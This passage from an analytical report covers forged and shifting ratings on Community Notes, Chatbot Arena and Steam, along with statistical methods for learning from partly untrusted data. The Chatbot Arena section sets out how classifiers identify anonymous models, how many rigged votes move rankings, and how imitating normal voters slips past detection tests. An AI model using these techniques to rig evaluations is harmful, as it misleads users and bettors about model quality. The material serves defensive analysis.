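Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in the publication rate of one side's notes. A real change in raters' views would also cause such a drop, for example if they lost confidence in the sources that side usually cites. Detecting the drop also requires knowing which side each note belongs to, and the algorithm's estimates of this can be poor.

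Another remedy is to give raters different amounts of influence. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the standard model counts all raters equally once it has accounted for viewpoint. The model also places newcomers near the middle of the viewpoint scale until they have rated enough notes, so it treats their first ratings as those of neutral people. Goyal and colleagues replace $i_n$ with $\rho_u i_n$, where $\rho_u$ measures how closely a rater's past ratings have followed the estimated quality of notes, after removing the effect of viewpoint. Weighting raters by how well the model predicts their ratings would be simpler, but it would reward partisans, whose ratings are the most predictable.

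Goyal and colleagues tested the change on 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. They inserted attacks into these data in which groups of 10 to 80 established raters from one side rated down well-liked notes from the other. The squared change in the attacked notes' scores was 8% to 39% smaller than under the standard model. They do not claim that the method withstands raters who plan their ratings to get around it, and they acknowledge that a reputation gives attackers something new to manipulate.

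### Losing support after display

X keeps rescoring a note after displaying it. Chuai and colleagues examined 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024. X displayed 43,782 of them and later withdrew 13,202 of those (30.2%). It was more likely to withdraw notes on posts about politics and health, and less likely to withdraw notes on posts about science and the economy.

The researchers compared ratings in the four hours before a note appeared with those in the four hours after, to see how display affected them. The number of ratings rose by 39% on average, with a 90% rise for notes that later disappeared and a 17% rise for notes that stayed. After display, raters who usually agreed with the note's author became more supportive, and raters who usually disagreed became more negative. Both shifts were larger for notes that later disappeared.

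The opponents supplied only 8% of the ratings in this period. When Chuai and colleagues reran X's algorithm without the opponents' later ratings, the scores of the withdrawn notes rose more than those of the others. They conclude that partisan or strategic rating explains the withdrawals better than poor quality does. As support, they note that most ratings after display were positive, and that opponents marked down notes that cited reliable sources.

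The rerun shows that these ratings lowered the scores, but not that the ratings were illegitimate. Removing critics' ratings from a bad note would also raise its score. Displaying a note also brings it to people who would otherwise not have seen it, and some of them will honestly dislike it. Chuai and colleagues say that their data can't clearly separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation.

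Evidence from outside the ratings can sometimes show that people acted together. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), an article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, describes an X user whose post about Jacqueline Kennedy had received a note. The user asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and about 24 hours later it lost its "helpful" status. The Tow Center found at least 20 similar appeals by this user and one other.

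The appeal proves that someone organised a campaign, but not that it worked, since three in ten displayed notes disappear anyway. Subscribers who responded may also have sincerely disliked the note, and whether such a campaign should count is a matter of judgement.

The publication Indicator found that during the 2024 UK election, five accounts rated down 97% of the corrective notes on 84 posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and others linked to the Conservative Party. The accounts also submitted notes saying that the posts needed no correction, sometimes in identical words. Two of them were active almost exclusively during the election. More notes than usual disappeared from these posts, although the group didn't succeed every time. Indicator could not establish who was behind the accounts, and it says some of their objections were correct.

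Five party supporters acting independently could have produced the same ratings, so the identical wording is the stronger sign of coordination. The extra disappearances are harder to attribute, because a prime minister's election posts attract many people who genuinely oppose any correction, and political notes disappear more often even without a coordinated campaign. Steve Nowottny, an editor at the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, told Indicator that partisan opposition may hide useful notes "whether coordinated or not".

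### Real change that begins in one camp

Opinion rarely changes everywhere at once, and bridging responds slowly when it changes in one camp first. Suppose 30% of each camp find a note helpful. New evidence then raises support in camp 1 to 90% but hasn't yet reached camp 2. In the simplified two-camp model, the intercept rises from −0.04 to 0.26, and the note stays hidden until support in camp 2 reaches 58%. The delay therefore depends on how quickly camp 2 changes its mind, and the note stays hidden indefinitely if it doesn't.

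The camps' sizes don't affect whether X displays a note. If camp 1 contains 70% of all raters, 72% of people now find the note helpful, but X still doesn't display it. A drop in support has a much quicker effect. If 90% of camp 1 and 80% of camp 2 find a note helpful, it disappears once support in camp 2 falls below 58%, whether the drop is real or forged.

This asymmetry may suit a fact-checking system whose designers consider a bad note worse than no note, but it also means that misleading posts on divisive subjects often get no note, as the Tow Center found. The chat assistant from the first example has no neutral option like showing no note, because it must give either A or B. If its designers required both camps to agree before it switched, neither a forger nor a real change of opinion in just one camp could force the switch. The assistant would keep giving the old answer even if most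 users disliked it.

The filter that removes raters who often disagree with notes' current status adds to the delay. People who change their minds early will disagree with the status of many notes, so X may discard their ratings.

Rating histories also go out of date. Suppose someone rates like a member of camp 2 for years and then adopts camp 1's views. Until their estimated factor changes to match, their support for camp 1's notes looks like support from camp 2. An impostor who imitates camp 2 for years before promoting camp 1's notes can produce the same record. X could give old ratings less weight so that a convert's factor would change sooner, but an impostor would then need a shorter history to pass as a member of camp 2.

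## Chatbot Arena: votes from anonymous visitors

Community Notes can judge raters by their past ratings, but Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models by votes, often has few past votes by which to judge a visitor. One much-studied set of 1.67 million votes came from about 477,000 visitors, an average of 3.5 votes each.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. By then it had more than 5 million monthly users, according to Arena.

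A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer or calls a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, visitors may vote as often as they like.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site turns votes into a ranking. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes at once, and gives less weight to votes on pairs of models that it shows often. On the usual scale for such rankings, a model with a 70-point lead over another wins 60% of their battles.

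### Honest reasons for a change

Genuine preference drift is normal on Chatbot Arena. Chiang and colleagues expected most early users to be hobbyists and researchers, and an audience of millions will have different tastes. Sudden surges of votes are also normal. Chiang and colleagues saw one whenever the site added models or updated the ranking, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists new models several times a week.

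The questions visitors ask also change. In September 2025, a popular new image model brought in visitors who asked for pictures in a part of the site where the models could not produce any. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records that the site removed these requests from the ranking for that part. The visitors were genuine, but their votes on these requests didn't measure what the ranking was meant to measure.

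In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles. The questions in these chats were longer, harder and more often about programming. The votes also favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier answers in the chat. Arena corrected for both biases by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry fit, which it could do because it had caused the change itself and knew which votes came from the new source.

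### How few votes it takes

The site's main built-in protection is that it hides the models' names, so a visitor who wants to promote a model doesn't know when it is answering. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that this protection is weak. They trained simple classifiers on replies from 22 models. With well-chosen questions, the classifiers recognised a given model with more than 95% accuracy in most cases.

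They then simulated rigging offline, using the 1.67 million historical votes. The simulated attacker voted only when the target model seemed to be one of the two being compared, so it cast no vote on most questions.

| Change in the target's rank | Forged votes | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| From 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

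Huang and colleagues estimated that altering the ranking takes roughly a thousand votes. Among the top five models, six of the eight possible one-place moves took fewer, and the other two took 1,236 and 3,125.

The fifth-ranked model had 47,703 votes, so the 3,127 forged votes made up about 6% of its new total. If it had been winning 60% of its battles, the forged wins would raise that to 62.5%, a gain of 18 rating points. A model with 1,000 votes would need only 66 forged wins for the same gain.

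Min, Pang and colleagues found in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) that an attacker can also use battles in which the target doesn't appear. If the target has met only model X and beaten it 60% of the time, the fit places the target 70 points above X, wherever X stands, so extra votes for X against other models lift the target too. Votes against a close rival also help, because the target rises when the rival falls. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) connects this weakness to the fact that the Bradley–Terry fit implicitly reduces to the Borda count, a voting method with the same problem.

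In offline tests on about 1.7 million historical votes, Min and colleagues found that hundreds of new rigged votes could improve a model's rank, though larger gains took more. With 20,000 rigged votes, a little over 1% of the total, models rose about ten places, compared with four when the attacker rigged only battles that included the target model. In a test where the target never appeared in a new battle, it still rose five or six places.

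A ranking's margins of error measure only sampling error, so they don't cover this risk. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) calculates how many forged votes a result can withstand. If A leads B by $\Delta$ votes in their direct battles, A stays ahead after up to $\Delta-1$ forged votes or $\lceil\Delta/2\rceil-1$ flipped ones. With 3,060 votes to 2,940, A would stay ahead after up to 119 forged votes or 59 flipped ones. The calculation works without identifying the forged votes, but it can't show whether a larger change is genuine.

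### Testing a voter against past votes

Chiang and colleagues proposed a test that compares the votes from each IP address with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. It records a vote as 1 if the second model of the pair won and 0 if the first did, and calculates

$$p=\frac{1+\text{past votes on this pair that are at least as high}}{1+\text{all past votes on this pair}} .$$

If 200 of 1,000 past votes went to the second model, a new vote for it gets a $p$ of about 0.2, and a vote for the first model gets 1. After $j$ votes, the test combines these values into

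$$M_j=-2\sum_{i=1}^{j}\ln p_i$$

and flags the visitor if $M_j$ exceeds a threshold from the chi-squared distribution with $2j$ degrees of freedom. It checks at five random points within the first 100 votes, so that a manipulator can't plan around the checks.

The test assumes that the new visitor's votes are *exchangeable* with the past ones, meaning that they come from the same distribution and their order carries no information. *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, uses the same test.

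Many honest visitors don't vote like the average visitor. In a small comparison by Chiang and colleagues, with another AI model as judge, GPT-4 beat a version of Llama 2 on 97% of questions about programming games but only 53% of questions about films. Someone who asks only about films will therefore vote differently from the average, even if nobody's taste has changed.

Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 25 anomalous visitors, who asked repetitive or meaningless questions such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 normal ones. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the anomalous visitors and one of the normal ones. Chiang and colleagues describe this as a true positive rate of about 90%, but that figure is the share of flagged visitors who were anomalous (13 of 14), and the test caught only about half of the anomalous visitors. If 1% of all visitors were anomalous, only about one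 in nine flagged visitors would be anomalous at the same rates.

These visitors were careless rather than strategic. The published formula is much worse at detecting someone who quietly favours one model. The threshold rises by about 2 per vote, but a vote for a model that wins half its battles adds at most 1.4 to $M_j$. The test would therefore never flag a visitor who always supports one model against equally strong rivals.

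### Early adopters and imitators

Huang and colleagues instead calculate how likely a visitor's whole series of votes would be if the visitor shared the usual preferences, and compare that likelihood with the same figure for simulated honest voters. The test flags the visitor if no more than 1% of the simulated voters have votes at least as unlikely.

Suppose a visitor votes in 20 battles, and in each one 80% of past visitors chose the favourite. The test then amounts to counting the visitor's votes for the underdog, and nine or more trigger it.

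| Visitor | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|
| Shares the old taste | 1% |
| Votes at random | 75% |
| Honestly prefers the underdog 60% of the time | 94% |
| Imitates the old taste but forges one vote for the underdog | 2% |

The test flags almost every early adopter of a new taste but almost no careful forgers. If everyone's taste changed this way and the site discarded flagged visitors' votes, no remaining visitor would have chosen the underdog more than eight times in 20. The old favourite would still lead by at least 60% to 40%, even though 60% of people now preferred the underdog. The site would then use these filtered votes as the baseline for testing the next visitors.

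Experiments confirm that detection is weak against attackers who imitate normal voters. Huang and colleagues' test could identify attackers who voted at random when the target model was absent, but attackers who followed the public ranking in those battles easily evaded it. Min and colleagues found that mixing in about 20% normal votes reduced the detection rate of one of their attacks to 20% and its effect by less than 15%.

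Min and colleagues also tried discarding individual votes against a strong historical favourite. With the cutoff at a 70% expected win rate, their attacks still gained six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under the loosest cutoff. This filter suppresses genuine changes in preference even more than the voter test does. If 80% of past votes favour A over B, it discards every new vote for B, so the remaining new votes all favour A even if opinion has completely reversed.

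Huang and colleagues have a more promising idea, which is to publish a slightly wrong ranking. Honest visitors don't know which models they are judging, so the errors can't easily affect their votes, while an attacker who copies the ranking also copies its errors. The site can then test whether a visitor's votes fit the published scores better than the true ones. An early adopter has no reason to share the errors, so this test should be less likely to flag real changes in taste. But larger errors make the ranking less useful even as they make imitators easier to detect, and an attacker with another source for the true scores could avoid detection.

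### Raising the price of a vote

Other defences leave the votes alone and make each one more expensive to forge. In Huang and colleagues' model, an attack costs

$$\left\lceil\frac{N}{m}\right\rceil c_{\text{account}}+N\,c_{\text{action}}+c_{\text{detector}} ,$$

where $N$ is the number of actions, $m$ the number allowed per account, $c_{\text{account}}$ the price of an account, $c_{\text{action}}$ the cost of each action and $c_{\text{detector}}$ the one-time cost of learning to recognise the target. They estimate this last cost at up to $440. With no defences, one account is enough and the other costs are close to zero.

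The table applies the formula to the rise from fifth to first place, with 206,000 questions and 3,127 forged votes. The assumed price of an account is $3, the monthly cost of a phone number in Selvam and colleagues' estimate for Community Notes.

| Defence | Accounts needed | Total cost | Cost per forged vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $440 | $0.14 |
| Login, 1,000 questions per account | 206 | $1,058 | $0.34 |
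| Login, 100 questions per account | 2,060 | $6,620 | $2.12 |
| Login, 10 questions per account | 20,600 | $62,240 | $20 |
| No repeated questions | 1 | $453,200 | $145 |

The last row uses Huang and colleagues' estimate that each new question costs $2.20, because the attacker must train a new classifier for it. This is probably too high, since Min and colleagues' classifier also worked on questions outside its training data. Their attacks also make use of more battles, so they should need fewer questions.

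Rate limits work only if a login or some other obstacle makes it hard to open new accounts. An attacker can also wait out a limit that resets every day. With 206 accounts and 100 questions per account per day, the attack takes ten days. Huang and colleagues suggest basing the limit on honest visitors' normal activity, for example the median, but a limit at the median would restrict up to half of them.

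Bot checks make every action more expensive for an attacker, though *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) reports that an automated test vote got past the site's checks in October 2024. Higher costs also won't stop an attacker who can afford to hire many real people.

Unlike the voter tests, these measures don't depend on past preferences, so they treat old and new tastes alike. With them in place, an attacker's money effectively sets the corruption budget, the number of votes they can forge. At $2.12 per forged vote, $10,000 buys about 4,700. The measures can still change who votes, however. Huang and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently if they have to log in, so a login requirement could itself cause drift.

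### Safeguards and incentives in 2026

When Huang and colleagues published their study, the site already had bot protection, rate limits and detection of malicious users, and it was adding logins and another bot check. Arena's April policy (2026) doesn't describe any of these measures. It requires at least 1,000 votes before a model enters the ranking. If those votes date from before the model's public release, the score stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

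Outsiders can't always check the votes for rigging. The Arena data in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) include each vote's time and question type but not the voter's identity, so no one can use them to test individual voters. An older public file, from August 2024, does include a scrambled identifier for each voter.

Huang et al. and Min et al. ran their rigging experiments offline, and the platform told Huang's group that it knew of no real attempts. That is weak reassurance, because careful imitators would pass the tests. The number of forged votes needed today may also differ from the number in the simulations. The research firm Sacra puts the total by June 2026 at 82 million votes, about 50 times as many as in the simulations, but a newly listed model may still have only about 1,000.

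The ranking now also matters to people who bet on it. According to DeFi Rate, the betting markets Kalshi and Polymarket will both use Arena's text ranking on 31 December 2026 to settle bets on AI models. Castle, in *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, points out that someone who rigs such a ranking needs the false result to last only until the market checks it. (Castle is a bot-detection company, so it has an interest in the threat.)

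In Castle's example, from June 2026, Spotify removed more than 500,000 artificial plays of a song and moved it from first to fourth place in its chart, but Kalshi had already paid out on first place. Nobody has shown that bettors were behind the plays. Arena could wait to see whether a sudden rise lasts, as a real change in taste usually would, but a bet that settles at noon leaves no time for that.

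## Steam reviews: people judge the reasons behind a surge

On Steam, Valve's online game store, customers recommend a game or advise against it and, unlike voters on Chatbot Arena, can explain why. This lets Valve look for the reason when a game's reviews change suddenly, and it has staff who do so.

Steam also makes fake reviews expensive. According to Steamworks' *User Reviews*, Valve's guide for game developers, a review counts towards a game's score only if its author bought the game on Steam and has played it, though the author can still ask for a refund afterwards. The harder cases involve real customers, as in *review bombing*, where many players post negative reviews within a short time to lower a game's score.

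### Histograms for the reader

Steam's review score is the share of reviews that are positive. Alden Kroll of Valve (2017) explained that it should estimate how likely a new buyer is to be happy with the game. Review bombers often object to something other than the game itself. In September 2017 they targeted *Firewatch* because its developer had filed a copyright complaint against the YouTube star PewDiePie, who had used a racist slur in a livestream.

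Valve considered and rejected three remedies. Removing the review score would have taken away a summary that customers wanted. Temporarily locking reviews would have stopped players from voicing their opinions. Counting only very recent reviews would have made every game's score fluctuate more.

Valve added a histogram to each game's page that shows positive and negative reviews over the game's lifetime. Readers can click a bar to see a sample of reviews from that period. GamesBeat reported that *Firewatch*'s page also warned of a high volume of negative reviews between 11 and 16 September. Readers had to work out the cause themselves, and the score still included the surge.

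A falling histogram can also mislead. Kroll noted that most games' reviews slowly get worse even if the games don't change, because the people most likely to enjoy a game buy it first.

### Staff look for the cause

In March 2019, Valve began to leave some surges out of the score. *User Reviews Revisited* (Valve, 2019) describes a tool that monitors all games for unusual review activity. The tool doesn't try to identify the cause of a surge. It alerts a team, which reads reviews and community discussions. If the team decides that the surge is an "off-topic review bomb", it marks the period, tells the developer and excludes all reviews posted in that period from the score. The reviews stay on the site, and customers can change a setting to count them again.

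Valve first ran the tool over the entire history of Steam reviews. Only a small number of the unusual periods it found were off-topic review bombs, so automatically discarding every surge would have removed mostly legitimate reactions. In 2019, Valve acted against 44 off-topic bombs, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve say they addressed 44 "review bombs" on Steam last year* (2020).

Valve considers a surge off-topic if its subject is unrelated to "the likelihood that future purchasers will be happy". This definition depends on whether feedback is relevant, which is separate from whether it is sincere. For example, a customer boycotting a publisher may be sincere but tell buyers nothing about the game, while a rival's employee who reports a real crash to hurt sales gives them useful information.

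The definition doesn't depend on whether a review is true, either. HotHardware's *Steam Under Fire As Game Devs Report Rising Hate Speech* quotes Valve saying that it can't verify the accuracy of statements in reviews. A surge of reviews about a false rumour that a game damages computers would apparently count as on-topic, because buyers would care if it were true.

### Complaints about copy protection

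Some review bombs protest copy protection (DRM, or digital rights management) or new licence terms. Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores* reprints the full post in which Valve explains why, after long debates, it decided to treat these complaints as off-topic. Valve argued that the "general" Steam player cares less about them, and that players who do care are often willing to read more before they buy.

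One could object that these reviews express the sincere preferences of paying customers, and that copy protection (DRM) can spoil a game for them. HotHardware lists unneeded DRM among the things that justify a wave of negative reviews.

Valve has a point about the size of the effect, though. Suppose 90% of a game's players are happy with it. The developer then adds copy protection, which makes the game unacceptable to the 10% of players who care about it. Now 81% of players are happy. If those who care are ten times as likely as the others to write a review, only 43% of new reviews will be positive. If Valve excludes the surge, the score stays at 90%.

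Excluding the surge gives the smaller error here, nine points instead of 38. But the complaint was relevant even by Valve's definition, since it predicts whether one buyer in ten will be happy. If more than about 44% of players cared, counting the surge would give the smaller error. Whether to exclude it therefore depends on how many players care. That can't be determined from the surge alone, and Valve published no figure.

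Now suppose that Valve knew every reviewer's identity and private motive, and exactly how many players cared about copy protection. It would still have to decide whom the score should serve. A score for several groups of players has the form

$$\text{score}=\sum_g w_g\,p_g ,$$

where $p_g$ is the share of group $g$ that is happy and $w_g$ is the weight that the group receives. Complete records would reveal every $p_g$, but the weights are a choice. A score for the average player is 81%, one for players who don't mind copy protection is 90%, and one for players who do is zero.

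Valve's current guide treats single reviews differently. It describes customers' views on business practices as "valid feedback", and even a review that moderators flag as off-topic counts towards the score. The same complaint can count on an ordinary day and be left out during a surge. This makes some sense, because ordinary reviews give a rough idea of how many buyers mind, whereas a campaign brings out everyone who minds at once. But it also lets a campaign avoid exclusion by spreading its reviews over many months, much as a boiling frog attack avoids setting off an alarm.

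### One surge excluded, one kept

Valve first applied the policy to *Borderlands 2*, in April 2019. Players had just learned that the sequel, *Borderlands 3*, would be exclusive to a rival shop, the Epic Games Store. Within about a week they posted 3,028 negative reviews of *Borderlands 2*, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Valve finally tackles review bombing as Borderlands 2 attacked over Epic exclusivity*. The game had not changed, and Valve excluded reviews from that period from its score.

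That same month, a fire badly damaged Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris. The publisher Ubisoft pledged money to help rebuild it and used its own store to give away *Assassin's Creed Unity*, which contains a detailed model of the cathedral. *Valve Was Not Sure What To Do About Positive Review Bombing* (Khan, 2019) reports that hundreds of positive reviews followed on Steam, where the game still cost money. This game hadn't changed either, but Valve kept the reviews.

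Valve's *Positive "Review Bombs"* (2019) explains why. The number of players had risen along with the number of reviews, as it does after a sale or an update, though Valve added that some negative review bombs show the same pattern. Staff also read many of the reviews, and most looked ordinary. Some players had apparently returned after years of updates and found they now liked the game.

Valve was less sure what the rest of the surge meant. Players may have valued the virtual cathedral more now that the fire had damaged the real one, or they may have been rewarding Ubisoft for its donation. The reviews had raised the game's overall score only from 59.7% to 61%, too little to make a real difference to its visibility in the store, so Valve left them in.

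Both surges responded to events outside the game, which Valve doesn't always count as off-topic. If an online game's support team lost their jobs, Valve would want the score to reflect that, because future buyers may get a worse game. It probably wouldn't want the score to reflect news about a developer's politics. By that standard, praise for a donation is no more useful to buyers of *Unity* than anger about a sequel is to buyers of *Borderlands 2*. The better reason for keeping the *Unity* reviews is that most of them were about playing the game.

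Valve originally defined review bombs as attempts to lower a score, and it admitted this definition might be wrong. If Valve removes temporary falls but keeps temporary rises, scores will be too high on average.

### What an excluded period costs

Excluding a period also removes reviews by people who took no part in the campaign. For *Borderlands 2*, these included about 2,000 positive reviews, according to GameRevolution's *Borderlands 2 review bombing is being addressed by Valve*. The positive reviews made up roughly two fifths of those Valve excluded.

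Valve accepts this loss because it expects surges to be temporary. For the 2017 post, it measured the weekly share of positive reviews around past review bombs. The share generally recovered, and Kroll inferred that later buyers were often as happy as earlier ones. Where the share stayed lower, he concluded that the complaint had affected later buyers too.

Leaving out a week of reviews makes the score only slightly less precise if opinion is stable. If opinion really changes during that week, reviews written after the exclusion ends will show it. Steam displays one score for the last 30 days and another for the game's lifetime, and the recent score will soon reflect the change.

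But a recovery is weaker evidence than Kroll suggested, because people who would be unhappy with the game can avoid it. In the copy-protection example, if the one player in ten who cares reads the angry reviews and doesn't buy, later reviews will again be 90% positive. Steamworks reports no correlation between review bombs and purchases, so perhaps few people stay away. However, losing a tenth of buyers could be hard to notice when sales vary from week to week.

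A surge can also end because the complaint succeeded. In 2024, months after the release of *Helldivers 2*, Sony announced that PC players would need a PlayStation Network account. The network isn't available in every country (GamesRadar+, *Helldivers 2 Steam rating nosedives*), so some customers faced losing a game they had paid for. Players posted about 218,000 negative reviews, and Sony withdrew the plan within days. Players then organised a campaign to reverse their reviews (Video Games Chronicle, *Helldivers 2 Steam reviews see a huge positive turn*). The surge was brief and coordinated, but its subject clearly mattered to buyers.

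Excluding a whole period works worst when a surge has several causes. ComicBook.com's *Steam Best-Selling Game Review Bombed by PC Gamers* (May 2026) reported that 65% of the 51,859 reviews *Slay the Spire 2* received in 30 days were negative. Some players disliked recent updates, while others objected to the studio working with the critic Anita Sarkeesian as a consultant. Excluding the period would also discard the complaints about the updates, which are plainly about the game.

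Valve says it can't read every review in a surge, but a random sample would be enough to correct the score. If staff read 400 of the roughly 34,000 negative reviews and found that 60% were only about the consultant, the true share would probably be between 55% and 65%. Removing those reviews would raise the proportion of positive reviews from 35% to somewhere between 54% and 61%, and the other complaints would still count.

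Sampling would work only as long as reviewers gave their real reasons. A reviewer who is angry about a consultant but knows the rule can complain about the updates instead. Staff can tell from the text whether a complaint is relevant, but not always whether it is the reviewer's real motive.

### Scores for narrower groups

In August 2025, Valve introduced separate review scores for different languages and turned them on by default, as GamingOnLinux's *Valve announce language-specific user review scores for Steam games* (2025) reported. If a game has a poor Polish translation, Polish speakers can now see a low score while everyone else sees a high one. Valve doesn't have to decide whether the complaint matters to customers in general. But as with the smaller camp of raters on Community Notes, an attacker needs fewer hostile reviews to shift a small language group's score.

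In February 2026, Valve also began testing an option for reviewers to attach their computer's specifications, according to 80 Level's *Gamers can soon add PC hardware details to Steam reviews* (2026). This should help readers judge whether a complaint about poor performance applies to them.

Playing time is another possible filter. Early in 2026, the free game *Highguard* received a flood of bad reviews within minutes of its release. Free games are easy targets because reviewers don't have to buy anything. The next day its rating was still "mostly negative", meaning fewer than 40% of reviews were positive. Among people who played for more than five hours on the first day, 78% of reviews were positive, according to PCGamesN's *Highguard's rocky release proves that Steam reviews aren't fit for purpose*. But someone who dislikes a game in the first hour rarely plays for five, so counting only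 reviews from people who played that long would also remove many honest critics.

The Epic Games Store surveys users at random, so angry players can't all decide to take part at once. Bond University's *Review bombing a dirty practice* describes this method as a way to keep feedback while avoiding review bombs. In the copy-protection example, those who care would supply only about a tenth of the answers, and if everyone replied, the survey would show that 81% of players were happy.

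## Checking against a small trusted sample and the origin of each label

A random survey like the Epic Games Store's provides a trusted sample if the store also knows that the respondents are real customers. Trusted answers cost far more to collect than ordinary votes, so the minimum number needed matters.

### A short list of possible answers

When forgers may have supplied half of the data or more, nobody can identify the true answer from the data alone. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gives the example of a forger who copies the honest half of the data but shifts the copy's average. An observer can't tell which half is honest, but can narrow the truth down to two candidates.

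*List-decodable learning* builds on this idea. An unknown share $\alpha$ of the data is genuine, and the rest may be anything. The learner returns a list of at most $m$ answers, at least one of which must be close to the truth.

The list can be short because every false entry needs data to support it. Suppose 1,000 accounts each rate hundreds of chat answers, and 250 are honest. The honest ratings cluster around a common average. To make a very different average equally believable, a forger needs about 250 accounts whose ratings cluster around it. The 750 forged accounts can form three such clusters, so the list needs about four entries.

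Charikar and colleagues prove that a list of order $1/\alpha$ is long enough in general. One entry lies within a distance of order

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}}$$

of the true average, where $\sigma$ limits the spread of the honest data in any direction. Their algorithm gives every data point its own estimate of the answer and keeps all the estimates inside a small region. Forged points can mislead the honest ones only by stretching this region, and points that stretch it too much stand out, so the algorithm removes them.

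*Semi-verified learning* adds a few data points known to be honest, which the learner uses to choose from the list of candidate answers. The chance that a particular wrong answer fits $k$ such points better than the right one shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows. As Charikar and colleagues note, about $\log m$ verified points can therefore choose among $m$ answers, so going from four candidates to 16 only doubles the number of points needed. Learning the answer from verified data alone would take many more points, because the number needed grows with the number of features to estimate.

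The weakness is that even the best answer on a short list may be far from the truth. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, asked whether a longer list could include a better one. They assume that the honest data follow a bell curve with the same known spread in every direction. To get within $\varepsilon$ standard deviations of the true average ($\varepsilon$ is an error here, not a forged share), they prove that the list must have about

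$$L=\exp\!\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

entries, up to a constant in the exponent, and that this many are enough. The list grows so quickly because candidates that lie close together can share the same supporting data. Choosing from it takes about $\log L/\varepsilon^2$ trusted points, however many features there are.

Suppose a quarter of the data is honest, there are 1,000 features, and an error of half a standard deviation is acceptable. With all constants set to one, the list has about 2,200 entries, and 31 trusted points are enough to choose among them, compared with about 4,000 if only trusted data were used. But the efficient algorithm's guarantee also requires an amount of untrusted data that grows exponentially with $L$, and here that amount has more than 900 digits. The reduction in trusted data also shrinks as the acceptable error gets smaller. For an error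 of 0.1, the formula gives a reduction only with more than about 190 features.

The result is a proof that a few trusted points could help a lot, but it is not yet a usable method. The best way to combine trusted and untrusted data is still an open question, and the proof doesn't cover yes-or-no votes.

### Several ratings from each person

*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) considers yes-or-no ratings. In their model each item has a true value, and each person rates $r$ items chosen at random. The learner also receives the true values of a few random items.

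With ten ratings per person, any set of ten items has 1,024 possible patterns of ratings. If honest people never make mistakes and more than one rater in 1,024 is honest, the true pattern has a share above 1/1,024 in every set, whatever the forgers do. The learner can therefore rule out all patterns at or below that share. Every set has at least one such pattern, because the patterns can't all be more common than average. Since the sets overlap, these exclusions leave only a few substantially different solutions for the whole collection, and the learner can use the verified items to identify the right one. If exactly one rater in 1,024 is honest, the forgers can make all the patterns equally common, and the ratings contain no information.

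If honest people independently give the wrong rating with probability $p$, the condition becomes

$$\alpha>\frac{1}{(2-2p)^r}.$$

For preferences, $p$ can stand for the share of honest people who disagree with the majority.

| Ratings per person | Honest share needed if honest people all agree | If they split 90–10 | If they split 60–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% | 83% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% | 69% |
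| 5 | 3% | 5% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 16% |

If each person gives one rating and honest raters split 60–40, forgers can erase the honest majority once they cast one-sixth of all votes (about 17%). Each additional rating per person makes it harder for forgers to hide what honest people think.

However, the method needs on the order of $n^r$ raters when each person rates $r$ of $n$ items. For 100 items, that is about 10,000 raters with two ratings each, and $10^{20}$ with ten. The number of verified items doesn't depend on $n$, but the fast algorithm's bound still exceeds a million when each person rates ten items. A slower algorithm needs only hundreds, and Meister and Valiant leave open whether a fast one could also need so few. The method also assumes independent errors, but someone who prefers the shorter answer to one question will often prefer it for the next.

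Meister and Valiant suggest another use for this method, which bears on whose preferences should count. A company with an old survey of all its customers could pay some students to rate a few products, then recover what students think of the other products, even though the survey didn't record who was a student.

A trusted expert can also help to expose bad raters. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2021) describes a method in which several people answer each question. Suppose 20% of raters are honest and make mistakes at most 1% of the time. Even if all the others are attackers, at most 80.2% of the crowd will answer wrongly, so any larger majority must be right. When the majority is smaller, the learner can ask the expert and drop the raters who answered wrongly. Attackers therefore either lose accounts or give correct answers. The number of questions the expert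 must answer stays constant as the dataset grows.

This method suits factual questions. Zeng and Shen extend it to comparisons, such as which of two restaurants is better, but they assume a single correct ordering and an expert who always knows it. Their guarantee also requires the honest error rate to be below a sixteenth of the honest share, or 1.25% in this example. If honest people split 60–40, no expert can say who is right, and dropping everyone who disagrees would remove 40% of the honest raters.

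### Why trusted votes must be fresh

Suppose the chat assistant has 10,000 trusted votes from last year, and 60% of them are for A. These votes confirm the old level of support, which removes any doubt about forgery in earlier months. But they were collected before A fell to 48%, so they would be the same whether people changed their minds or an attacker caused the fall. Trusted votes collected after the fall can distinguish the two cases, because support for A among them should be near 48% if opinion moved and near 60% if it didn't.

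NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards institute, gives a formula for the number of votes needed to tell two rates apart:

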